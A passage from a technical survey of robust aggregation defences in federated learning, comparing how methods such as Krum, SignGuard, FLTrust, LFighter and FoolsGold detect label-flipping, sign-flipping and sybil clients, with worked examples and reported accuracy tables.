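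In a large network, most of the distance also comes from parameters that carry little information about labels. When Jebreel and colleagues relabelled cats as dogs, the honest and label-flipped updates were about 2,500 apart, less than 1% of the length of either. Reversing the update's signs would have moved it by about 702,000. The output layer contributed only about 0.2% of the squared distance between the honest and label-flipped updates, so the change there would barely affect Krum's scores.

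### Honest clients with rare classes

Under label skew, an honest client's update may be the farthest from the rest. Allouah and colleagues point out that the server can confuse a false gradient with a correct one from a client whose data are unusual.

Suppose one of the seven honest clients holds a rare class, which adds a vector b to its update. Its Krum score is 10k² + 5‖b‖², in the same units as before, because it is far from all five of its neighbours. A flipper has two other flippers nearby and scores 10k² + 12. The honest client therefore looks more suspicious than the flippers once b is more than 1.55 times as long as g. If b is perpendicular to g, FABA removes the honest client first once b is more than 1.41 times as long as g.

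Such differences are realistic. In the earlier example of honest updates with length 1 and a mean of length 0.2, a typical update differs from the mean by 4.9 times the mean's length. If b is long enough, Multi-Krum keeps six honest clients and one flipper, so it excludes two of the three attackers, and the average is still 0.71g. But the model learns nothing from the client with the rare class, and the server may exclude that client in every round if its data stay the same.

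### Mixing updates before comparing them

One remedy is to average updates in small groups before comparing them, so that unusual honest clients stand out less. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) propose that the server assign clients to groups, or buckets, at random, average the updates in each group, and pass these averages to Krum or another robust rule. Averaging two honest updates halves the squared noise, and the extra computation is negligible.

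A single attacker affects the average of its whole bucket. If the server pairs up ten clients at random and three of them are flippers, the chance that all three land in different pairs is two in three. In that case, 30% of the clients affect three of the five averages. When a flipper is paired with an honest client, their updates largely cancel, leaving mostly noise.

Allouah and colleagues choose the groups by distance instead. In their nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with ten clients and no rare class, each average contains seven updates. If noise doesn't change which updates are closest, each honest client's update becomes the average of all seven honest updates. Each flipper's update becomes the average of three flipped updates and four honest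 ones, which is 0.14g and so points in the right direction. The mean of all ten rises from 0.4g to 0.74g.

Mixing also lets a rare client differ more from the other honest clients before it is left out of their averages. It stays among their seven nearest until b is twice as long as g, after which a flipper replaces it.

Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits with strong label skew (α = 0.1) and four attackers among 17 clients. All clients used momentum. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, in percent, averaged over five runs. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

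| Rule | Attack | Rule alone | With buckets | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Label flipping | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Krum | Sign flipping | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Label flipping | 33.3 | 70.2 | 93.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Sign flipping | 28.0 | 51.0 | 85.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Label flipping | 36.9 | 70.2 | 94.8 |
| Trimmed mean | Sign flipping | 27.5 | 51.0 | 84.8 |
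| Geometric median | Label flipping | 93.9 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Geometric median | Sign flipping | 57.9 | 91.3 | 86.3 |

Under label flipping, Krum alone was barely better than guessing, and mixing raised its accuracy to 93.1%. With the geometric median, buckets did better than mixing, but under a subtler attack accuracy fell to 39.8% with buckets and was 81.3% with mixing. The plain mean did comparatively well under strong skew in Peng and colleagues' tests, but Allouah and colleagues ran it only without attackers, where it reached 98.0%. Their results therefore don't show whether it would have beaten any of these combinations under attack.

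Mixing compares every pair of updates, so its cost grows with the square of the number of clients, as Krum's does. It also needs an estimate of f. Its guarantee concerns κ, the largest possible ratio between a rule's squared error and the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. Mixing changes κ to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

With one attacker among 100 clients, the factor in front is 0.08, a large improvement for a rule like Krum, whose κ is always above 1. With three attackers among ten clients, the factor is 3.4, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement, although the worked example shows that mixing can still help.

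### Comparing one layer at a time

Large layers dominate the distance between whole updates. In one of the image networks that García-Márquez and colleagues used, one layer had 1.6 million parameters and another had about 600. If entries in both layers differ by similar amounts, the small layer contributes about 0.04% as much to the squared distance as the large one.

García-Márquez and colleagues therefore run Krum separately on each layer and join the chosen layers into one update, which may contain layers from different clients. They combine this with the median-length clipping and cosine distance described earlier. In the attack they tested, some clients gave random labels to some of their images. The table shows average test accuracy, in percent, over the last ten rounds. The cosine versions include clipping.

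| Data | Krum | Krum by layer | Krum with cosine distance | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, evenly divided | 83.6 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| Clothing, evenly divided | 84.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Digits, one client per writer | 90.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Smiling or not, one client per celebrity | 72.3 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The gain was largest for the celebrity photographs, where clients' data differed most clearly. But accuracy improved by similar amounts in most tests without attackers, so the changes seem to help mainly by making better use of honest updates.

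Splitting by layer didn't help every rule. García-Márquez and colleagues also tested a rule that averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores. They call it Bulyan, but it is a form of Multi-Krum because it lacks Bulyan's second step. Under attack it reached 82.6% on CIFAR-10, and 82.7% when the server applied it layer by layer. With cosine distance and clipping on whole updates, it reached 94.6%, ten points more than Krum with both changes.

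One advantage of comparing layers separately is that the server can reject a label flipper's output layer, where false labels leave the clearest trace, and still use its earlier layers. But an attacker also gets a chance to be chosen in every layer, and one bad layer can be enough to ruin the model. García-Márquez and colleagues found that very long updates to the layers that rescale a network's internal signals could do this if the server didn't clip them.

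## Screening clients by direction of updates

Sign flipping keeps the length of an update and reverses its direction, so it should show up most clearly in a test that ignores length. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two updates u and v, which is their inner product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Replacing a client's update u with −u changes only the sign of its cosine similarity with another client's update. If the cosine with each honest client's update would have been 0.3, it becomes −0.3, however much the attacker amplifies the flipped update.

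If all updates have the same length h, the squared distance between two of them is 2h²(1 − cos), so distance and cosine rank pairs in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the lengths differ. In the example with ten clients and noise k = 3, a flipper could tie with honest clients under Krum by using 36% more examples per batch, which reduced the noise in its update and made it shorter. Its cosine with an honest update is −0.11, slightly more suspicious than the −0.10 of an ordinary flipper.

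Direction helps much less against label flipping than against sign flipping. When Jebreel and colleagues relabelled one client's cats as dogs, the whole update turned by 0.41° (a cosine of 0.99997). The next section therefore compares output layers.

### What to compare each update with

The server has no access to the right direction, so it needs a reference for it. In the same example of seven honest clients and three flippers, two honest updates share only g and otherwise contain independent noise, so their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + k²), or 0.10 at k = 3. The expected cosine between an honest update and a flipped one is about −0.10.

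Cosines this small are still measurable in a large model, because two unrelated vectors with a million independent entries typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. The entries of real updates are correlated, so the cosines between unrelated updates spread more widely around zero.

Averaging several updates gives a less noisy reference. The mean of six honest updates is g plus noise with a squared length of 1.5‖g‖², and a seventh honest client's cosine with it is 1/√(10 × 2.5) = 0.20. But the server can't leave out the flippers before it has found them. With the three flippers included, the mean of the other nine updates is only g/3 plus noise, and the honest client's cosine drops to 0.10. If the flippers triple their updates, the mean is −g/3 plus more noise, and the cosine is −0.05. A flipper's cosine is then −0.02, because the other nine clients include only two flippers, so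 by this measure honest clients look slightly more suspicious than flippers.

The table gives expected cosines at k = 3 for several references. The row for the coordinate-wise median assumes Gaussian noise spread evenly over the parameters.

| Reference | Honest, s = 1 | Flipper, s = 1 | Honest, s = 3 | Flipper, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each other client (median of nine cosines) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
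| Mean of the nine others | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Mean of the nine others, lengths equalised first | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median of the nine others | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| Mean of all ten, including the client itself | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Update trained on a root set, as noisy as a client's | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The server should therefore scale the updates to equal length, or use a median, before it compares directions. It should also leave each client's update out of the reference used to judge that client. Otherwise the client's own noise raises its cosine similarity to that reference, and a client that flips its update and triples it scores highest.

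Equal update lengths don't help if the three flippers send identical copies of one reversed update. Each copy has a cosine of 0.37 with the mean of the other updates, compared with 0.08 for an honest client's update. A flipper's median cosine with the nine other clients' updates is still −0.10, because only two of those nine are copies.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest this median of pairwise similarities in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*. It takes as many comparisons as Krum. They also suggest comparing each client's update with the previous round's aggregate, which takes only one comparison per client. If that aggregate was the mean of the seven honest updates and g has hardly changed since, an honest client's cosine with it is 0.21. However, the first round has no previous aggregate, and if attackers reverse the aggregate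 in one round, the next round's reference points the wrong way and the screen favours flippers.

### Counting signs

Xu and colleagues' screen, SignGuard, uses a simpler feature, the shares of an update's entries that are positive, zero and negative. They designed it against an attack called A Little Is Enough, in which attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter and send μ − zσ with a small z. If μ = 0.1, σ = 1 and z = 0.3, the false value is −0.2, which is well within the honest range but has the wrong sign. Xu and colleagues prove that such an update can be closer to the honest mean than some honest updates, and can have a higher cosine similarity with it. SignGuard can still detect the update by its unusual number of negative entries.

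1. The server finds the median length M of the updates and passes those between 0.1M and 3M.
2. It picks a random tenth of the parameters and calculates each update's shares of positive, zero and negative entries there.
3. It groups the clients by these shares with Mean-Shift, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and passes the largest group.
4. It takes the clients that passed both tests, shortens any update longer than M to length M, and averages.

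SignGuard needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but it assumes that honest clients form the largest group. It can miss sign flipping when an update has about as many positive entries as negative ones. Flipping changes a split of 55% positive and 45% negative to 45% and 55%, but it leaves an even split unchanged. Xu and colleagues found nearly even splits in ResNet-18, so they tested a variant, SignGuard-Sim, that uses cosine similarity to a reference as well as the shares of positive, negative and zero entries.

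In the 2021 test, 50 clients each held an equal share of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and ten of them flipped the signs of their updates without amplifying them. The table gives recall and false-positive rates calculated from the reported selection rates, along with the best accuracy reached during training.

| Screen | Recall | False-positive rate | Flippers' share of the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
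| None | 0% | 0% | 20% | 79.6% |
| SignGuard | 61% | 31% | 12% | 88.6% |
| SignGuard-Sim | 90% | 24% | 3% | 92.5% |

Accuracy without an attack was 93.2%. Multi-Krum reached 92.4% against the same flipping clients, so screening by direction had almost no advantage over screening by distance in this test, although Xu and colleagues had to tell Multi-Krum the number of attackers. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, Multi-Krum fell to 42.6%, while SignGuard-Sim reached 92.6%. Inverse label flipping lowered the plain mean's accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 92.0%, and left SignGuard-Sim at 92.3%.

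Excluding a quarter of the honest clients did little harm because they all held the same mix of classes, but under label skew their mixes would differ.

The length limits were essential. When Xu and colleagues removed them and let the flippers amplify their updates 100-fold, clustering alone left accuracy at 25.3%. At that amplification, a single flipper that gets past the clustering outweighs all the honest clients. Adding back either the length test or the clipping raised accuracy above 92%, though the flippers could then amplify only threefold.

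### Grouping clients by pairwise cosines

Li and colleagues also found that screening clients by cosine similarity requires a limit on the length of their updates. Their method, ClippedClustering, adds this limit to an existing method that splits clients into two groups by cosine similarity and averages the updates from the larger group.

1. The server records the length of every update it has received so far and takes the median of this history as the limit τ.
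2. It shortens every longer update to τ.
3. It computes the cosine distance, 1 − cos, for each pair of clients.
4. It starts with every client in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, until two groups remain.
5. It averages the updates in the larger group.

Clipping doesn't change the directions of updates, so it doesn't affect the grouping, but it limits the damage when an attacker ends up in the larger group. Honest updates usually shrink as the model converges, and because τ is the median of the whole history, it reacts slowly and may become loose late in training.

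In the example with ten clients, the expected cosine distance is 0.90 between honest clients and 1.10 between an honest client and a flipper. The procedure therefore puts the seven honest clients in one group and the three flippers in the other, even if the flippers send identical updates, which made Krum choose a flipper at k = 3.

Li and colleagues tested screening by direction in 2023 on CIFAR-10, with five attackers among 20 clients. Their version of sign flipping reverses every local step, and the false updates could be long after 50 steps. To skew the data, they divided each class among the clients using α = 0.1. The table gives test accuracy in percent under this attack, except in the last column.

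| Local steps | Data | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Clustering without clipping | ClippedClustering | ClippedClustering, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | 57.6 | 68.8 | 61.9 | 77.9 | 81.6 |
| 1 | Skewed | 26.5 | 10.0 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 76.8 |
| 50 | Even | 10.0 | 73.9 | 10.0 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| 50 | Skewed | 10.0 | 48.6 | 10.2 | 24.3 | 62.5 |

With evenly divided data and 50 local steps, the attack lowered ClippedClustering's accuracy by less than two points. With skewed data it lowered accuracy by 38 points, and the coordinate-wise median, which does not compare directions, did twice as well. Under label flipping with 50 local steps, ClippedClustering reached 63.1% on evenly divided data, below the plain mean's 69.5%.

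Li and colleagues also measured the cosines between honest updates. With one local step, the cosines varied widely, and many were negative even when the data were evenly divided. With 50 steps and evenly divided data, the updates pointed in almost the same direction. The noise model predicts this, because 50 steps average over 50 batches. If the gradient stays about the same during those steps, k² falls from 9 to 0.18 and the expected cosine rises from 0.10 to 0.85. Extra steps can't remove differences in the data, and the cosines were lower under label skew.

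Label skew can make the cosine similarity between honest clients' updates negative. Suppose ten honest clients train an untrained single-layer model, each holding images of a different class, and the average features are the same for every class. Apart from a common factor, each client changes its own class's row by 0.9 and every other row by −0.1. The cosine between any two clients' updates is then −0.11. If one client flips the sign of its update, its cosine with each of the others becomes +0.11. This is an extreme case, because real classes differ in their average features, but it shows why a negative cosine doesn't prove an attack.

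An honest client with a rare class is easier to tell apart from a flipper if the class adds a vector perpendicular to g rather than one that opposes it. If the perpendicular vector is three times as long as g, the client's expected cosine with other honest clients falls from 0.10 to 0.07, still well above a flipper's −0.10. Under Krum, a perpendicular vector 1.55 times as long as g was enough to make such a client score worse than a flipper.

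The method always splits clients into two groups, so it excludes some even when nobody is attacking. An attacker who sees the honest updates can also exploit the grouping rule. Li and colleagues had attackers run the clustering on the honest updates and measure the average cosine between the two groups. The attackers then crafted a vector just similar enough to join the larger group while pointing as far as possible from the honest mean. With one local step and evenly divided data, training suffered little when up to 15% of clients were attackers, but on skewed data it diverged at 15%.

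### Electing a sign for each parameter

The cosine similarity between two updates depends mostly on their largest entries. Suppose an honest update has one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 0.5, and an attacker copies the large entry and reverses all the small ones. The cosine between the two updates is 0.60, although 99 of 100 signs disagree. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts matching signs between each pair of updates and uses the counts to weight a vote on each parameter's sign.

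1. For each pair of clients, the server takes the share of parameters on which their signs agree and subtracts the share on which they disagree. The result is their sign concordance.
2. For each client, it counts the clients with which the concordance is positive, including the client itself, subtracts the number with which it is negative, and divides by the number of clients. Negative results become zero. This is the client's concordance ratio ρ.
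3. It clips each update to the median length, then limits each entry to the median magnitude for that parameter.
4. It keeps only the entries that were among the largest tenth in the client's original update and sets the rest to zero.
5. For each parameter, the clients vote on the sign with weights ρ.
6. The server averages only the values that have the winning sign. It can also blend the result with earlier rounds by momentum.

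With seven honest clients and three flippers, an honest client should get ρ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A flipper gets (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4, which is set to zero, so it has no vote. At k = 3 with Gaussian entries, two honest clients agree on only about 53% of the signs, but with many parameters that is enough to make the concordance positive. Amplifying the updates or sending identical copies does not change these ratios.

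The main tests used CIFAR-10 with five clients, α = 1 and two attackers. In the attack closest to sign flipping, both attackers send the opposite of the honest average. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the last five rounds. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

| Version | Opposite of honest average | Label flipping | Amplified updates | No attack |
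|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Equal votes (ρ = 1 for all) | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Weighted votes, without steps 3 and 4 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Giving clients equal votes failed against the reversed average, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose each of the three honest clients has a 60% chance of voting for the right sign of a parameter, and both attackers always vote for the wrong one. With equal votes, the right sign wins only if all three honest clients vote for it, which happens 22% of the time. Without the attackers' votes, it wins 65% of the time.

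Steps 3 and 4 protect against amplification, but they lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.81 when there was no attack. They probably remove some useful detail. On photographs of skin lesions from six hospitals, the full method was less accurate than FedAvg, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that it discards small gradients that help tell similar classes apart.

FedSECA assumes an honest majority whose members mostly agree with one another. With 64 clients, it remained stable up to 48% attackers and collapsed above 50%. In a group of five with two attackers, an honest client that disagrees with just one of the two other honest clients loses its vote, because its score is (2 − 3)/5. If all clients lose their votes, no sign wins, and only the momentum term keeps the model moving. The number of client pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, and Benjamin and colleagues intend the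 method for groups of fewer than 100.

### Trusted data at the server

A server with a root set can compute its own reference update, which the clients can't influence. Cao and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020 as FLTrust, which Li and colleagues classify as a trust-based scheme.

1. The server trains the current model on the root set and obtains its own update r.
2. It gives each client i the weight cᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, r)), where uᵢ is the client's update.
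3. It rescales every client's update to the length of r.
4. It takes the weighted average:

Σᵢ cᵢ (‖r‖/‖uᵢ‖) uᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ.

In the example with ten clients, every honest client has an expected weight of 0.10 and every flipper has zero, whatever the amplification. This would still hold with nine flippers among ten clients, so FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. Training on nine times as many root examples would reduce the noise in r to k = 1 and raise the honest cosines to 0.22. (The section on setting the threshold reports FLTrust's scores in later comparisons.)

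The method relies on the root set having correct labels and resembling the clients' data. If the root set lacks the rare class from the earlier example, the client with that class gets 27% less weight than other honest clients. If training on the rare class moves the model in the opposite direction from training on the other classes, that client's weight may drop to zero. A label flipper whose update points in almost the same direction as an honest client's keeps nearly its full weight.

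The server can also use its trusted data to test the effect of an update directly. Kritharakis and colleagues calculate the loss of each client's model on this data and divide the clients into two groups by loss, using the lowest and highest losses as starting points. The server then averages the low-loss group. This test is closely related to the cosine with r when updates are small, because a small update lowers the loss on the root set if its cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative. The loss also depends on the update's length, so a harmful update is easier to detect when the attacker amplifies it.

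A 2025 experiment evaluated the loss test with ten clients, five of which attacked from round 15 of 50 onwards. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy after the attack began was 65.5% under sign flipping and 64.9% under label flipping with the loss test, compared with 67.0% without an attack. The plain mean reached 1.9% and 31.8%, respectively. Multi-Krum, given the correct number of attackers, matched the loss test on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Multi-Krum reached 49.8% and the loss test reached 98.4%.

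These conditions were favourable because all clients had the same mix of classes and the trusted root set came from the same dataset. For CIFAR-10, the root set had about 5,000 examples, as many as each client held, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works with a hundred. Under label skew, an honest client that has trained on two classes may have a high loss on a balanced root set, and the server could then exclude it along with the attackers.

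### Learning normal cosines in a clean phase

A server without trusted data can instead assume that the first rounds are free of attackers and use those rounds to learn how similar honest updates usually are. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) does this using the cosine similarity between clients' last-layer gradients.

1. In each of the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server divides the clients into two groups by cosine similarity. It treats the larger, denser group as normal and averages only that group's updates.
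2. It records the mean and standard deviation of the normal group's cosine scores. At the end of the clean phase it averages these figures over the rounds to get μ and σ.
3. In later rounds it accepts a client only if its score lies within a chosen number of standard deviations of μ.

If μ = 0.8, σ = 0.05 and the limit is two standard deviations, the server accepts scores from 0.7 to 0.9. Rejecting higher scores, such as 0.95, may help against attackers who send copies but could exclude honest clients whose updates are very typical.

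Sameera and colleagues used 50 clients, with half taking part in each round and data skewed at α = 0.5. Between 5% and 25% of clients relabelled one class as another. The table compares the share of that class that the final model still recognised when 25% of clients were attackers and the attack began after five clean rounds.

| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
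| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 80.5% | 88.8% | 83.5% | 92.3% |
| CIC-Darknet2020, network traffic | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 76.8% |

The attackers joined only after the clean phase, as GShield assumes. If they take part from the start, their cosines may enter the profile, or they may even form the denser group. Sameera and colleagues didn't test this case or sign flipping.

A fixed profile can also go out of date. In the noise model, the cosine between two honest updates falls from 0.50 at k = 1 to 0.10 at k = 3, and k tends to rise during training, so a profile from the first five rounds could later reject most honest clients. This did not happen in the experiments, which ran for 50 or 100 rounds, but an operator who trains for longer would need to update the profile, and attackers could then try to shift it gradually.

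### Proving that the server screened correctly

All these methods require clients to trust the server to apply the screen as announced. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (September 2026) describes a protocol that lets clients check that it did. Clients scale their updates to a common length, publish commitments to them, and send the actual values to the server, which then screens the updates.

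1. It adds up the scaled updates to form the reference.
2. It calculates each client's cosine with this sum.
3. It accepts clients at or above a fixed threshold, or alternatively at or above the mean cosine of the round.
4. It restores the original lengths of the accepted updates and averages them.
5. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs of the cosines, the decisions and the average. The proofs don't reveal which clients it excluded, or how many.

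The reference is the sum of the scaled updates because sorting values for a median or comparing all pairs would make the proofs much larger. Scaling the updates first prevents amplified ones from dominating the sum. But the sum includes each client's own update, so at k = 3 a flipper has an expected cosine of 0.15 and an honest client 0.40. A threshold of zero would accept both. The threshold of 0.903 used in the speed tests would reject everyone in this example, so a fixed threshold has to suit the noise level. Using the mean cosine as the threshold avoids this problem, but it can exclude up to half of the honest clients when nobody is attacking.

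Attackers can defeat this reference by sending identical updates. If the three flippers send the same reversed update, its cosine with the sum is 0.58 and the honest clients' is 0.33, so the server would exclude honest clients first. Step 4 restores the original lengths, so an amplified update that passes the cosine test enters the average at full length unless the server also limits length.

The accuracy tests used the fixed threshold and 30 clients training a model to recognize handwritten characters, with 10% to 40% of the clients attacking. Under label flipping, the screen correctly identified every client as honest or attacking. When the attackers' updates stayed as close to the honest updates as those were to one another, it identified 91% of clients correctly with 10% attackers and 81% with 40%. The model's accuracy stayed around 81% to 83%, compared with 83.1% for FedAvg without an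 attack. The tests didn't include sign flipping.

Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points across three datasets and all attacks, compared with 2.8 for the coordinate-wise median, which excludes no clients, so the main benefit is that clients can check the server's work. At the scale tested, the proofs took minutes to create and check and occupied hundreds of megabytes. The largest proofs grow with the number of parameters times the number of clients. The protocol also assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious. The proofs show that the server followed the rule, but the rule can still exclude the wrong clients if attackers control the reference.

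## Finding label flippers from the output layer and reported accuracy

False labels are easiest to detect in the output layer, so several detectors examine only that layer. AntiFLipper also has clients report how well the current model predicts their labels.

### Why whole updates dilute the evidence

Suppose every parameter in an update contains independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and false labels add 600 to the squared distance between an attacker's update and an honest one. With d parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates has a standard deviation of √(8d). The table applies this to ResNet18 with ten classes and assumes that the whole 600 falls in the output layer's rows for the two affected classes.

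| Part compared | Parameters | Standard deviation between honest pairs | Effect of the false labels, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | about 11 million | 9,400 | 0.06 |
| Output layer | 5,130 | 203 | 3.0 |
| Rows for the two classes | 1,026 | 91 | 6.6 |

The false labels add the same amount in each case, but in the whole update random variation hides it.

Jebreel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted updates from simulated clients. With a digit model of about 22,000 parameters and evenly divided data, honest and label-flipped updates formed separate groups in plots of the whole update, the output layer, and the output-layer rows for the two classes involved in the flip. With ResNet18 and evenly divided photographs, whole updates no longer separated, but output layers did. When the photographs were divided unevenly among clients (α = 1), only the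 rows for those two classes separated clearly.

### Projecting the row of one class

Alongside their attack experiments, Tolpegin and colleagues proposed a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

1. The server picks a class that attackers may be relabelling.
2. It takes that class's row from every update it has received over many rounds.
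3. It rescales each parameter to have mean 0 and variance 1.
4. It uses PCA to reduce each row to two numbers, and plots them.

In tests with 50 clients, of which 2% to 20% were attackers, the attackers' updates formed a visibly separate group. At 2% there was only one attacker, which would have taken part in about 19 of the 190 rounds plotted. Its updates formed a group only because the plot pooled those rounds.

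If the operator doesn't know which class to suspect, the server has to repeat the procedure for every class. The procedure also produces a plot, so someone still has to decide which group is malicious.

All these tests used evenly divided data. Under label skew, a class's row may vary most because clients hold different numbers of examples of that class. The 2025 version of *AntiFLipper* tested this detector on CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers. The detector raised accuracy from the plain mean's 47.2% to 70.3% with evenly divided data, but only from 51.0% to 53.6% with label skew (α = 1).

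### Finding the two classes automatically

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues designed a detector, published as *LFighter* (2024), that finds the affected classes by itself. For data that are evenly mixed or moderately skewed, it works as follows.

1. The server measures the length of each class's row in every client's output-layer gradient and adds up the lengths over all clients.
2. It takes the two classes with the largest totals as the probable source and target of the relabelling.
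3. It splits the clients into two clusters using only those two rows. The method, k-means, assigns each client to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignment stops changing.
4. For each client, it finds the largest angle to any other member of the same cluster. It averages these angles over the cluster and multiplies the result by the cluster's share of clients.
5. It discards the cluster with the lower score and averages the other one.

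The score is low for a cluster that is small, dense or both. Suppose 14 honest clients have an average largest angle of 60° and six attackers have one of 30°. The scores are 0.7 × 60 = 42 and 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the server discards the attackers. With ten clients on each side, the scores are 30 and 15, and the server still discards the attackers. Jebreel and colleagues reported that the method stayed robust in tests with attacker shares of up to 50%.

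The density part of the score relies on attackers agreeing more closely than honest clients. If 12 honest clients had an average largest angle of 20° and eight attackers had an average of 40°, the honest group would score 12 and the attackers 16, so the server would discard the honest clients. Like ClippedClustering, the method also discards at least one client in every round, even when there are no attackers.

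Jebreel and colleagues measured how much accuracy on the attacked class fluctuated during training, because a service may start using a model before training ends. They divided the standard deviation of that accuracy by its mean. On photographs with α = 1 and 40% attackers, this ratio was 0.15 for LFighter, 0.28 for plain averaging and 0.45 for Multi-Krum, compared with 0.14 for plain averaging without attackers.

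If each client holds only one class, two clusters are not enough, because honest clients form one cluster per class. The server then uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that does not need the number of clusters in advance. Attackers who relabel 7s as 1s form a cluster close to that of the clients with real 1s, and in both clusters the longest row is the one for class 1. The server discards the smaller of the two, which works as long as honest clients with the target class outnumber the attackers. In a test with 100 clients, ten of them with 7s and ten with 1s, the server excluded no honest clients.

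However, this version also discards every client that fits into no cluster, so that it can catch a lone attacker. It would also discard an honest client that is the only one with examples of its class.

To choose which version to use, the server can have clients report which classes they hold, or it can check the gradient of each class's bias, a constant that the output layer adds to the class's score. If a client has data from only one class, this gradient is negative for that class and positive for all the others.

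LFighter looks for one source class and one target class. Attackers who relabel every class spread their effect over all the rows of the output layer, so the two rows LFighter examines contain only part of the evidence.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) keeps the whole output layer but compares clients indirectly, treating two clients as alike if they have similar angles to the other clients.

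1. The server calculates the cosine similarity between the output-layer gradients of every pair of clients. Each client then has a list of its similarities to all clients.
2. It uses PCA to reduce each list to two numbers, which gives each client a point in a plane.
3. It takes the median of each coordinate as the centre and calculates the cosine between each client's point and this centre.
4. It adds this cosine to the client's total from earlier rounds.
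5. It subtracts the first quartile of all the totals, the value that a quarter of them lie below, and sets negative results to zero. The results, divided by the largest, are the weights for the average.

The running total makes a persistent attacker easier to recognise than in a single noisy round. Because the cutoff is a quartile, the server always excludes five of 20 clients. If four are attackers and the ranking is perfect, it excludes all four and one honest client. If none are attackers, it excludes five honest clients, a false-positive rate of 25%. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer assume that at most 20% of clients are attackers. If eight of the 20 were attackers, at least three would keep some weight.

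### When agreement is the warning sign

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which penalises clients that agree too closely. Most screens instead treat a client that agrees with many others as probably honest.

The method targets sybils, multiple clients that one attacker registers under different identities. Fung and colleagues trained a digit model with ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit. When they added one sybil that labelled 1s as 7s, the model read 35.9% of test 1s as 7s. With two sybils, it read 96.2% as 7s. With equal client weights, the share of 1s labelled 7 was one half with one sybil and two thirds with two, so the jump fits the threshold of one half derived earlier for typical images.

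When honest clients have different data, their updates point in different directions. Sybils all push towards the same false label, so their updates resemble one another. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) describes how to detect sybils by this similarity. The method doesn't need an honest majority, but each class must appear in at least one honest client's data.

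1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far. Random variation partly cancels in these sums, while a common goal remains.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of sums, using the output layer and giving more weight to parameters that matter more for predictions.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity v to any other client.
4. It "pardons" clients that resemble a more suspicious one. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies client i's similarity to client j by vᵢ/vⱼ.
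5. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity and divides all the weights by the largest.
6. It replaces each weight a with ln(a/(1 − a)) + 0.5 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. In effect, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.40 to both of them. Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.40 × 0.40/0.95, or 0.17. Its weight is then 0.83, and each sybil's is 0.05. If the other clients are less similar to anyone than this honest client is, the last step gives every honest client full weight and the sybils none.

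FoolsGold doesn't require the number of attackers as an input, and more sybils give it more evidence. In a test with 990 sybils and ten honest clients, the attack succeeded only when Fung and colleagues removed the last step. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there was no other attacker for it to resemble.

Two sybils can also disguise their agreement. If both want to send the update a, one can send a + z and the other a − z, where z is any vector. The two updates may look different, but their sum is still 2a. This attack worked when the server compared all the parameters and failed when it compared only the most important 10%. When the server compared only the top 1%, honest clients began to look like sybils.

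#### Honest clients that agree

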